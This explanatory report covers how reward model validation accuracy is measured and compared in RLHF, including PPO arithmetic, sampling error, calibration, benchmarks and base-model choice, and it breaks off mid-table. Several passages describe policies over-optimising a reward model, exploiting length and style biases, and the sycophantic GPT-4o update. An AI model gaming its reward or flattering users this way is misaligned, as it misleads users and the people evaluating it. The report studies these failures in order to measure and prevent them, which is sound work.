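# Reward Model Validation Accuracy: What It Shows, How It Compares Across Base Models, and How Large a Reward Model PPO Allows

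## What a reward model is and what its validation accuracy measures

A reward model is a language model with a different output layer, which gives a single score for an answer to a prompt instead of a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers fit the scores to human judgements, then use them to train a second language model towards answers that people like. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

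Developers need a learned score mainly for tasks where a program can't check the answer, such as judging whether a story is engaging. Programs can test whether code runs or a sum is correct, and some developers now train with rule-based rewards in those domains, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out.

In this report, the base model is the language model that a developer starts from when training the reward model, and the policy is the language model that learns from the reward model's scores.

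### From a prompt to a label

HelpSteer3-Preference, a public dataset of over 40,000 comparisons from NVIDIA, is an example of the data used to train reward models. Wang and colleagues took prompts from collections of real conversations. A prompt might ask for a Python function that removes duplicate lines from a file. Two different language models from a pool of 17 then answered each prompt. The two answers and a label marking the better one make up a preference pair.

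For coding prompts, the labellers have work experience in software engineering. Three to five of them independently compare the two answers on a scale from -3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. They may search the web but not consult a language model. They are also asked to check that the code has enough comments and follows established style, so a reward model trained on their labels will tend to score tidy, commented code higher, whether or not a particular user cares about that.

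Suppose four labellers score a pair of answers +2, +2, +1 and -2. Wang and colleagues keep the three scores that agree best, here the first three, and round their average of 1.67 to 2, so the second answer is preferred. They discard any pair whose three closest scores still differ by more than 2. If the average rounds to 0, they count the pair as a tie and leave it out of reward model training. This cleaning removes the pairs on which people disagree most, so accuracy should be higher on the remaining pairs than on the raw judgements.

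OpenAI's InstructGPT project collected comparisons more efficiently by having each labeller rank between four and nine answers to a prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily, so when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (learned peculiarities of its training data) within a single pass. Keeping all of a prompt's comparisons in one batch prevented this and raised accuracy on pairs not used in training.

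### The Bradley–Terry loss

To learn from labels like these, the developer needs an assumption that links scores to preferences. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r_chosen for the score of the preferred answer and r_rejected for the score of the other. The model sets

P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^-(r_chosen - r_rejected)).

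A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training then adjusts the reward model's weights to make the labels it has seen as probable as possible, which means minimising, over all the training pairs, the average of

loss = -log sigmoid(r_chosen - r_rejected).

With a gap of 1, the loss on a pair is 0.31. If the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round, with a gap of -1, the loss is 1.31. The size of the gradient that widens the gap is one minus the Bradley–Terry probability, which is 0.73 for a gap of -1, 0.27 for a gap of 1, and only 0.05 for a gap of 3. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the model ranks wrongly or narrowly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also gives the loss in the equivalent form log(1 + e^(r_rejected - r_chosen)). Another textbook, *From Approximation to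 Emergence* (2026), describes the training as logistic regression on score differences.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves it unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore has meaning only relative to the scores of other answers. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their reward model's scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

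The model also doesn't distinguish disagreement among labellers from indifference. If half the labellers like short answers and half like long ones, the best-fitting gap between a short and a long answer is close to zero, as it would be for two answers that everyone finds equally good.

### One step of PPO

Policy training uses these scores, and the classical algorithm for it is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains the calculation, which a toy answer of three tokens is enough to illustrate.

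The policy receives a prompt and samples an answer, token by token. The reward model reads the prompt and the finished answer and returns a score, say 1.2. Next comes the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before PPO began. For every token in the answer, the training code compares the probability under the policy with the probability under the reference model and subtracts

β × (log policy probability - log reference probability)

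from the reward. Ivison and colleagues set β, the penalty coefficient, to 0.05 by default. If the policy gave the first token a probability of 0.50 and the reference model gave it 0.25, the penalty is 0.05 × log 2, or about 0.035. Let the two models agree on the second token, and let the third cost 0.009. The reward model's score counts only at the last token, so the reward still to come is 1.156 at the first token and 1.191 at the second.

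A fourth network, the value model, predicts that reward from the unfinished answer. Suppose it predicted 0.9 before the first token and 1.3 before the second. The first token turned out 0.26 better than expected, and the second 0.11 worse. PPO raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, but its objective gives no further benefit for changing a token's probability beyond a set limit (20% in Ivison and colleagues' settings). The same update moves the value model's predictions towards 1.156 and 1.191. Working code smooths these estimates somewhat but follows the same logic.

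| Network | Job in a PPO step | During PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Trained |
| Value model | Predicts the reward still to come | Trained |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities for the penalty | Frozen |
| Reward model | Scores the finished answer | Frozen |

The value model commonly starts as a copy of the reward model, as in InstructGPT, so a larger reward model usually means a larger value model.

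The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the sum of the penalty's log-probability differences over a whole answer, averaged over the answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

### What validation accuracy counts

Before training a reward model, the developer sets some preference pairs aside. Validation accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so that nobody whose prompts appeared in training also appeared in validation. In a typical example from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model scores both answers in each of 1,024 pairs, and its accuracy is the number of pairs it orders correctly divided by 1,024. If it orders 737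 correctly, the accuracy is 72%.

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, and 100% is unrealistic because labellers disagree with each other. In the InstructGPT project, two labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. The project's reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of other labellers with 69.6% accuracy.

The count depends only on the order of the two scores, not on the size of the gap between them. Here are the score gaps for three invented reward models on the same four pairs. A negative gap is a mistake.

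| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Accuracy | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | -0.01 | 75% | 0.69 |
| Model B | 2 | 2 | 2 | -0.1 | 75% | 0.28 |
| Model C | 2 | 2 | 2 | -6 | 75% | 1.60 |

Model A barely separates good answers from bad, so a policy would get almost the same reward whatever it wrote. Model C makes only one mistake, but it is very large, and a policy that finds answers like the rejected one in pair 4 will get a high reward for them. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* calls for checking calibration as well as accuracy. Among pairs with a score gap of 1, for example, the higher-scoring answer should win about 73% of the time.

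Accuracy also doesn't depend on the overall scale of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, but in PPO it shifts the balance between reward and penalty exactly as dividing β by ten would. It is less clear how much this hurts in practice. Ivison and colleagues did not normalise their scores and found PPO quite robust to differences in range, whereas Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, put every reward model on a common scale before comparing them.

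The most serious omission, in my judgement-free accounting of the arithmetic, concerns answers that are not in the validation set.

During PPO, the reward model scores only answers written by the policy, called on-policy answers. HelpSteer3-Preference contains answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, and a developer's own policy is unlikely to write quite like any of them. The policy also changes during training. Razin and colleagues warn that validation accuracy can be misleading when the validation answers differ from the policy's. One of their reward models ranked 76% of pairs correctly on answers from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, but only 59% on answers from the policy it was about to train.

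Accuracy still became the usual measure, mainly because measuring it takes much less compute than running PPO. On a pod of 256 of Google's TPU chips, Ivison and colleagues needed about 10 hours to train a reward model with 13 billion parameters, and 3 days to run PPO with it on a policy of the same size. Generating answers took more than 95% of the PPO time. Validation only scores existing answers, with one pass through the reward model for each, so 1,024 pairs need 2,048 passes, which take minutes. Comparing reward models through PPO also requires more than one run per candidate, because the best value of β differed between Ivison and colleagues' smaller and larger reward models. Finally, accuracy can be compared directly between reward models with quite different score ranges.

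### Gold rewards and over-optimisation

Checking whether a reward model has trained a good policy requires a standard of quality, and human labels are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense with a method that many later experiments copy. They treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on 90% of the pairs, and kept the rest for validation. They could then train a policy against a small reward model and measure its gold reward at any point.

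Using a gold model in place of human labelers has two limitations. The gold model always marked its higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels had none of the noise of human ones. The method also can't reveal flaws that the gold model shares with the reward models trained on its labels.

Gao and colleagues used each reward model with both PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling trains no policy. It draws n answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence from the original model depends only on n and equals log n - (n - 1)/n. This is 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so even a very large number of samples changes the output only modestly.

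With either method, further training or a larger n kept raising the small reward model's score, while the gold reward rose and then fell. This fall in gold reward as the reward model's score keeps rising is called over-optimisation. For best-of-n sampling, the gold reward fitted the curve d(α - βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is unrelated to PPO's penalty). The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, beyond which the answers are worse than the initial model's.

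A developer can catch overfitting by checking held-out data, but the reward model's validation accuracy does not reveal over-optimisation. The reward model is frozen during PPO, so this accuracy is the same at the peak of the gold reward and long after the collapse. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and his lectures give the example of OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model sycophantic. One reward signal had overpowered the others in training. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers said it felt off, but no evaluation tracked sycophancy.

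Someone choosing a reward model has to decide which base model to train it from, how large to make it when three other networks must run alongside it, and how far to trust the accuracy figure used to rank the candidates. These decisions affect one another, since the most accurate candidate may be too large to run alongside the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models even when the policy had 175 billion parameters.

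## How to measure validation accuracy, and when a difference is real

Most mistakes that inflate validation accuracy happen when the developer splits the data.

### Preparing the validation pairs

The developer should put all the pairs from a prompt in either training or validation. Suppose a labeller ranks four answers to one prompt in the order A, B, C, D. If the pairs A–B and A–D go into training and A–C goes into validation, the reward model learns to score A highly and will probably rank A–C correctly without assessing C well. Splitting the pairs at random therefore gives a higher accuracy than the model will reach on new prompts.

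The same prompt can also appear twice with a few words changed, so the search for duplicates comes before the split. Ouyang and colleagues treated prompts with a long common prefix as duplicates and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. Training data can overlap with public benchmarks too. Skywork, a developer of open reward models, removed 4,957 pairs from its public training data because their prompts overlapped with the RewardBench benchmark, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

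When labellers call a pair a tie, neither response is the correct choice, so the pair can't be scored for accuracy. Most developers leave these pairs out, as the HelpSteer3-Preference team did. This removes some of the hardest pairs, so developers should report how many they removed and apply the same rule to every reward model they compare.

Reward models also produce ties. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reward model that scored a correct answer about Schrödinger's cat 4.48 and a wrong answer, different by one word, 4.47. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, both scores round to 4.46875. *RM-Bench* counts a pair as correct only if the preferred answer scores strictly higher, so this tie would count as a mistake. Giving half a point is fairer, since a coin toss would settle half of such ties correctly. The worst choice is to count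 a mistake only when the rejected answer scores higher, because a model that gave every answer the same score would then reach 100%.

Finally, the developer should report accuracy by category as well as overall. The safety pairs in *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) include requests for dangerous content, where the refusal is the better answer, and harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the helpful answer is better. The reward model UltraRM-13B preferred the refusal for only 18% of the dangerous requests and the helpful answer for 94.8% of the harmless ones. For Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, a chat model that the benchmark also scored, the figures were 93% and 41.6%. Their overall safety scores of 54.3% and 76.3% do not show that UltraRM-13B favours complying with nearly everything and Qwen1.5-14B-Chat favours refusing.

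UltraRM-13B showed the same weakness in a second kind of test. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) froze each reward model and trained a small classifier on its internal representation of an answer, to see whether the representation contained enough information to predict human ratings of six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. With UltraRM-13B, the classifier was correct 90.9% of the time on coherence but only 54.5% on harmlessness, close to chance. With Llama 2 13B Chat, an ordinary chat model of the same size, it reached 78.1% on harmlessness.

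### Comparing the reward model with a trivial rule

A reward model's accuracy of 62% means little if a one-line rule reaches 56%. The usual rule to compare against is to prefer the longer answer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests this rule on three preference datasets and trains reward models from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. In WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, people labelled the answers. In Stack, the labels came from votes on a technical question site. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with extra instructions (such as to be unhelpful) that made one of them worse.

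| Dataset | Prefer the longer answer | Reward model | Reward model trained on length-balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 61.9% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, the reward model beat the rule by less than 6 points. For the last column, Singhal and colleagues discarded training pairs until longer answers were preferred about as often as shorter ones. The WebGPT reward model then did little better than chance, although the smaller training set may explain some of the drop. The Stack model still reached 61.9% accuracy with almost no correlation between score and length, so it had learned from something other than length. The RLCD result is harder to interpret because the model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length after the balancing.

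A developer can check whether a reward model favors longer answers, without retraining it, by measuring accuracy separately on validation pairs where the preferred answer is longer and pairs where it is shorter. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the preferred answer was longer in 58% of the pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would give 58% accuracy. A reward model with 80% accuracy on those pairs and 50% on the rest would reach 67% overall, but it would do no better than chance when the better answer was shorter. PPO could then raise the reward model's score by making the policy's answers longer.

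### Sampling error and paired tests

The validation pairs are a sample of all the pairs that the developer might have collected, and another sample would give a somewhat different accuracy. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

√(p(1 - p)/n).

For an accuracy of 70% on 1,000 pairs, the standard error is 1.45 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the result is 70% ± 2.8 points. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs, so narrowing it to ± 1 point takes about 8,100 pairs. Results by category have wider intervals because each category has fewer pairs. One of RewardBench's subsets has 46 pairs, and at 70% its interval is about ± 13 points.

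Pairs from the same prompt are not independent, so the formula gives too narrow an interval for them. If each prompt contributes m pairs and the results of two pairs from one prompt have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m - 1)ρ. Ranking four answers gives six pairs per prompt. With a correlation of 0.2 the factor is 2, so 1,000 such pairs carry as much information as 500 independent ones, and the interval widens to ± 4.0 points. The simplest remedy is a bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts with replacement about a thousand times and measures how much the accuracy varies.

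When two reward models score the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree help determine which model is better. Both get the easy pairs right, and both usually miss the pairs with a wrong label. Checking whether their confidence intervals overlap wastes information because it ignores that the models scored the same pairs.

Suppose model A reaches 72% and model B 70% on the same 1,000 pairs. They disagree on 150 of them, and A is right on 85 of these and B on 65. If the models were equally good, each would win about half of the disagreements, and the lead of 20 would have a standard error of √150, or 12.2. The test statistic is therefore

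z = (85 - 65)/√(85 + 65) = 1.63.

In this test, called McNemar's test, a lead needs a z of at least 1.96 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this one could easily be luck. Two equally good models would produce a lead at least that large, in either direction, about one time in ten. The 95% interval for A's advantage runs from -0.4 to 4.4 points. On 5,000 pairs with the same proportions, A would win 425 disagreements to 325, z would be 3.65, and the interval would run from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

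The number of disagreements matters as much as the size of the lead. If A and B had disagreed on only 50 of the 1,000 pairs, with A winning 35 to 15, the lead would still be 2 points but z would be 2.8. Disagreement is often this low between two checkpoints from one training run, because they make mostly the same mistakes. A developer can use the disagreement rate to decide how many pairs to label. With 15% disagreement, about 2,900 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point lead, and detecting a 1-point lead takes four times as many.

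The test accounts for random variation in which pairs were sampled, but not in training, where the same recipe with a different random seed produces a slightly different reward model. Someone choosing between two finished models can ignore the variation from training. To conclude that one base model or dataset is better than another, the developer has to train each recipe with several seeds and check that the lead is larger than the spread across seeds.

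### Choosing a checkpoint and reporting its accuracy

Developers usually save several checkpoints, try several learning rates, and keep the reward model with the highest validation accuracy. That accuracy overestimates how well the model will do on new pairs, because its top score is partly due to chance on this particular validation set.

The figures above give the size of the bias. Suppose any two of ten equally good reward models disagree on 15% of 1,000 pairs. The part of each model's sampling error that it doesn't share with the others has a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, and the largest of ten such errors averages about 1.5 times that. The best-scoring model will therefore appear about 1.3 points better than it is, on average, which is more than half of the 2-point lead the developer may be trying to interpret.

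The remedy is a third set of prompts that the developer uses once, after making every choice. Huo and colleagues picked the learning rate for each of their classifiers on one held-out set and measured accuracy on another. Published comparisons don't always do this. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists the best result across seeds and training settings for each combination of base model and data, which favours the combinations tried most often. A developer who repeatedly checks a public benchmark during training is using it as a validation set, and should no longer report its score as a test result.

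### The ceiling that label noise sets

Since labellers disagree, even a perfect reward model would score below 100%. The rate at which they agree shows roughly how far below.

Assume that every pair has a truly better answer, and that each labeller picks it with probability q, independently of other labellers. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

q² + (1 - q)².

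Agreement of 73% gives q ≈ 0.84. A reward model that always picked the truly better answer would match the labels about 84% of the time, so that is the ceiling on accuracy. Developers often use the 73% agreement rate as the ceiling, which is too low because agreement includes the errors of two labellers, while accuracy compares the model with only one.

The same assumptions convert a measured accuracy into an accuracy against the true preference, a. The model matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

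measured accuracy = aq + (1 - a)(1 - q).

With q = 0.84 and a measured accuracy of 72%, a is about 82%. Measured gaps between models are the true gaps multiplied by 2q - 1, here 0.68, so a true lead of 3 points appears as about 2.

These figures are close to those of the InstructGPT project, where labeller agreement was 72.6 ± 1.5% and reward model accuracy was 72.4 ± 0.4%. Accuracy fell to 69.6 ± 0.9% for labellers outside the training data. Ouyang and colleagues measured this drop by dividing their labellers into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth, in rotation and with three random seeds. The drop is too large to be sampling error, but small enough to show that most of what the model learned carries over to other people. A separate group of labellers, who produced no training data, agreed with each other 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. The 77.3% isn't a ceiling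 for the 69.6%, because the two figures describe different people.

The formula's weakest assumption is that every pair is equally hard to label. If half the pairs had an obvious winner and the other half were coin tosses, labellers would agree 75% of the time, and the formula would give a ceiling of 85%. The real ceiling would be 75%, since no model can predict a coin toss. The real ceiling always lies between the agreement rate and the value the formula gives. For InstructGPT that range is 73% to 84%, so the 72.4% could be almost as good as a reward model can get on these labels, or it could leave 11 points to gain.

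The calculation also assumes that a truly better answer exists. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) argue that people disagree systematically over values, how to read the labelling instructions, and how to weigh helpfulness against harm. They cite agreement of about 63% on Anthropic-HH, a widely used dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. The calculation still works if "better" means "preferred by most labellers", and it gives a ceiling between 63% and 76% for this dataset. But matching the majority's preference 82% of the time is a weaker achievement than matching the truth as often, because a policy trained to please the majority may consistently displease everyone else.

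Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling on older human-labelled test sets, including Anthropic's, at 60–70%, but reward models have exceeded that range. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, measured 72.0% on Anthropic-HH with a 13-billion-parameter Llama chat model, which is well above the 63% agreement but below 76%.

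An accuracy above the agreement rate can also arise because the reward model shares the labellers' mistakes. The conversion assumes that the two sets of mistakes are unrelated. If hurried labellers favour longer answers, a reward model trained on their labels will make the same mistakes on the same pairs, and these will count as correct. The measured accuracy then overstates the model's quality, and more data from the same labellers would not reveal this.

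Collecting more labels per pair reduces the random part of the noise. With q = 0.84, the majority of three labellers is right 93% of the time, so relabelling the validation pairs this way raises the ceiling from 84% to 93%. This costs far less than relabelling the training data. It also shows whether the disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in a few pairs, which the developer needs to know to place the ceiling within its range.

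### Calibration

To check calibration, the developer converts the score gap for each validation pair into the Bradley–Terry probability that the higher-scoring answer wins. The developer then groups the pairs by that probability and counts how often the higher-scoring answer won in each group. The observed win rate should match the predicted probability. Here are invented results for 1,000 pairs.

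| Pairs | Average predicted probability | Share won by the higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|
| 400 with small gaps | 55% | 56% |
| 350 with medium gaps | 70% | 68% |
| 250 with large gaps | 93% | 80% |

The accuracy is 66%. The expected calibration error, which is the average difference between the last two columns weighted by the number of pairs, is 4.4 points. Almost all of it comes from the large gaps. The 80% accuracy is measured on 250 pairs and has an interval of about ±5 points, so the 13-point difference is real. The 2-point difference in the middle row is well within the noise.

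Label noise limits how large a gap can be justified. If every label has a 16% chance of being wrong, the labels can't favor any answer more than 84% of the time, so no gap should exceed log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.7. A model that often produces gaps of 3 on such data is overconfident, regardless of its accuracy.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out pairs, corrects general overconfidence without changing accuracy, but it can't correct overconfidence about one kind of answer. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gaps on individual training pairs and found that in the overwhelming majority of pairs the model got confidently wrong, it had scored the longer answer higher. A single calibration table for all pairs can miss this, so the developer should make one table for pairs in which the longer answer scores higher and another for the rest.

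Qin and colleagues found that their reward models' gaps on Anthropic-HH clustered near zero, while GPT-4, when asked how much better the preferred answer was, spread the pairs over four grades from "negligibly better" to "distinctly superior". They concluded that the models separated good and bad answers too weakly. However, the Bradley–Terry loss should also produce small gaps when labellers often disagree, and a histogram of gaps can't distinguish the two explanations. A calibration table can, because if a model separates answers too weakly, the answers it favours will win more often than it predicts.

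They tried to fix this by training the reward model to score two responses further apart when GPT-4 rated them further apart. This raised accuracy on Anthropic-HH from 60.8% to 61.7%. Even on 6,192 pairs, the size of the helpfulness test set that RewardBench takes from Anthropic, each figure would have an interval of ± 1.2 points, so it would take a paired test to tell whether the 0.9-point gain is real.

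### Public benchmarks and what leading reward models score

Accuracy on one developer's validation set can't be compared with accuracy on another's, which is why public benchmarks exist. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues built RewardBench, the first widely used one, with five sections drawn mostly from existing test data.

| Section | Pairs | What the reward model has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Good and clearly worse answers to open-ended prompts |
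| Chat Hard | 456 | Answers of similar quality, and polished answers to a slightly different question |
| Safety | 740 | Refusals and harmful answers, or helpful answers and needless refusals |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct and incorrect maths solutions, and code with and without a bug |
| Prior Sets | About 17,200 | Human-labelled pairs from earlier projects |

The final score is the average of the section scores, with Prior Sets at half weight because its labels are noisy. In the other sections, people verified that the preferred answer is better, often because the other answer has a concrete flaw such as a bug, so label noise barely limits accuracy and a good reward model should approach 100%.

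The best open model in the 2024 RewardBench paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0%, with 96.9% on Chat and 76.8% on Chat Hard. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that INF-ORM, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, later reached 95.0%. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model, scored 90.1% without any training as a reward model, by reasoning about the two answers before choosing one. The same model got 67.6% on RewardBench 2, a harder successor with four answers per prompt. When most candidates score above 90% on the original RewardBench, it does little to separate them.

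Part of the problem was how the easier pairs were built. In one Chat subset, GPT-4 Turbo wrote every preferred answer and Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, wrote every rejected one. A reward model can pass such a test by recognising the style of a strong model, without checking whether the answer is right.

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to close this loophole. For most prompts, GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the rejected one contains a subtle error. The benchmark has 529 maths prompts, 441 safety, 228 code and 129 chat, for a total of 1,327. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each version of the preferred answer with each version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

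Easy accuracy covers comparisons in which the preferred answer has the more elaborate style, Normal accuracy covers those in which the styles match, and Hard accuracy covers those in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Hard pairs matter because a more elaborate style can raise a wrong answer's score. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the reward model that could barely separate the two short answers gave its highest score, 4.66, to a longer version of the wrong one.

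In 2024, the best of nearly 40 reward models on the benchmark, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%, and its Hard accuracy of 46.6% was below chance. It chose correctly on only 28.4% of the Hard maths pairs, so for those prompts the style of an answer influenced the score far more than its correctness did.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists RM-Bench results for Skywork's second series of reward models. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 74.4%, higher than every model in the 2024 comparison. The 8-billion-parameter version based on Llama 3.1 reaches 92.8%, and a version trained on 40 million preference pairs reaches 96.0%. RM-Bench is now also close to saturated, at least for the top models.

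*Patterning in Practice* also shows why accuracy is worth reporting at each of the three difficulty levels. Its method reduces the influence of style on a reward model trained from Gemma 2 9B. Average accuracy rose only 1.7 points, from 66.9% to 68.6%, but Hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 52.6% while Easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 82.0%. The reward model had stopped relying on formatting that favoured the right answer in the Easy pairs.

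The other leading systems of 2026 score in the same range as Skywork's. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a judge that follows a written evaluation procedure, consulting checklists and running code where needed. It scored 85.0% on RewardBench 2 and 91.5% on RM-Bench, against 84.1% and 92.8% for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, so scores near 85% have an interval of at least ±1.6 points, and the 0.9-point difference doesn't establish which system is better.

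A reward model that scores high on one benchmark can score much lower on another, or on human preferences. Starling-RM-34B, a 34-billion-parameter reward model, scored 81.4% on RewardBench. In the comparison Wang and colleagues made for their diffusion reward model, it scored 67.1% on RM-Bench and 62.8% on PPE's human-preference pairs, which come from real users.

Averages over benchmarks have the same weakness as averages over categories. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a Skywork reward model had the highest average over three benchmarks, at 90.3%. But it scored 64.1% on the part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, while a method that judges answers against learned written criteria scored 81.9%. Skywork did better on RewardBench's safety section, with 95.7% against 82.8%. A developer whose policy mainly has to follow formatting instructions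 would choose the wrong reward model by picking the one with the higher average.

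## Comparing base models for a reward model

A reward model's benchmark score depends on more than its base model. Skywork built two reward models from Llama 3.1 8B, the first on about 80,000 preference pairs and the second on 26 million. Malik and colleagues measured them at 73.1% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2. Since both used the same base model, the 11-point difference came from how they were trained. To find out which base model is better, a developer has to train a reward model from each candidate under the same conditions.

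### What to hold fixed and what to tune

Every candidate base model must be trained on the same preference pairs, and these should be the pairs the developer plans to use, because the best base model can change with the data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two collections of pairs, separately and combined. The Llama model scored 5.7 points higher on RewardBench 2 when trained on the Tulu collection (270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o) and 6.0 points higher when trained on Skywork's 80,000 pairs. When trained on both collections, the Qwen model scored 0.5 points higher.

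The loss function, the number of training epochs and the cutoff length for long answers should match too. Models split text into tokens differently, so a limit of 1,024 tokens keeps more of an answer for one model than for another. A limit that almost no answer reaches avoids this problem.

All candidates also need the same validation set, and it helps if part of it comes from outside the domain of the training data. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) compares language models fitted with small output heads for making decisions, which are similar to reward models. Its smallest and largest Gemma 4 models both scored 85.0% on the kinds of task they had trained on, but on held-out tasks the smallest scored 85.6% and the largest 90.5%. This comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the largest model trained for one epoch and the smallest for two.

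The learning rate and the checkpoint need tuning for each base model. With the Tulu 3 8B SFT model and one epoch on the Tulu pairs, Malik and colleagues got 57.2% at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, 60.0% at 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 55.6% at 2 × 10⁻⁵. Two epochs at the middle rate gave 63.5%, and three epochs at the highest rate gave 49.8%. These results span almost 14 points, more than the gap between most pairs of base models in the same study. Comparing base models at a single learning rate therefore partly measures which model that rate suits.

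Each base model should also get the same number of tuning attempts. Malik and colleagues ran most of their early sweeps on Tulu 3 8B SFT, which gave that model an advantage. It still scored only 68.2%, compared with 72.8% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so extra tuning can't explain Llama's lead.

*trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), which describes an open-source library for RLHF, includes an early comparison of reward models with between 160 million and 20 billion parameters. The team used the library to train each model for one epoch on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, without tuning the settings separately for each one. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021, had the highest accuracy, 0.72. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the preferred answers before training it as a reward model added up to 2%.

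The 20-billion-parameter model may have done worse only because the shared learning rate didn't suit it. The amount of data could also have mattered. In a side experiment with synthetic labels, the 20-billion-parameter model learned fastest up to about 120,000 training examples, after which the 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better.

### Forty chat models on the same data

By December 2024, more than half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench used Llama 3 models as their base. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) tested whether Llama 3 was a good default. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using two training methods for each.

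One way was to train for one epoch with the usual Bradley–Terry loss on HelpSteer2-Preference, a small public dataset of preference pairs and a predecessor of HelpSteer3-Preference. For each base model, they tried ten learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, saved a checkpoint every 20 steps, and kept the one with the highest validation accuracy.

The other way was to train by regression on HelpSteer2, which contains the same answers with separate ratings for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. The reward model learns to predict each rating by minimizing the squared error. Because this gives several numbers per answer, Ahrabian and colleagues searched for the weighted sum that ordered the most validation pairs correctly. They again tried ten learning rates per model, this time with two epochs.

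They scored every reward model on RewardBench's four main sections and compared models of similar size.

| Size group | Loss | Llama default | Best model in the group | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion | Regression | 67.8 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 78.6 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) | 10.8 |
| Under 3 billion | Bradley–Terry | 55.6 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 69.9 (Gemma 2 2B) | 14.3 |
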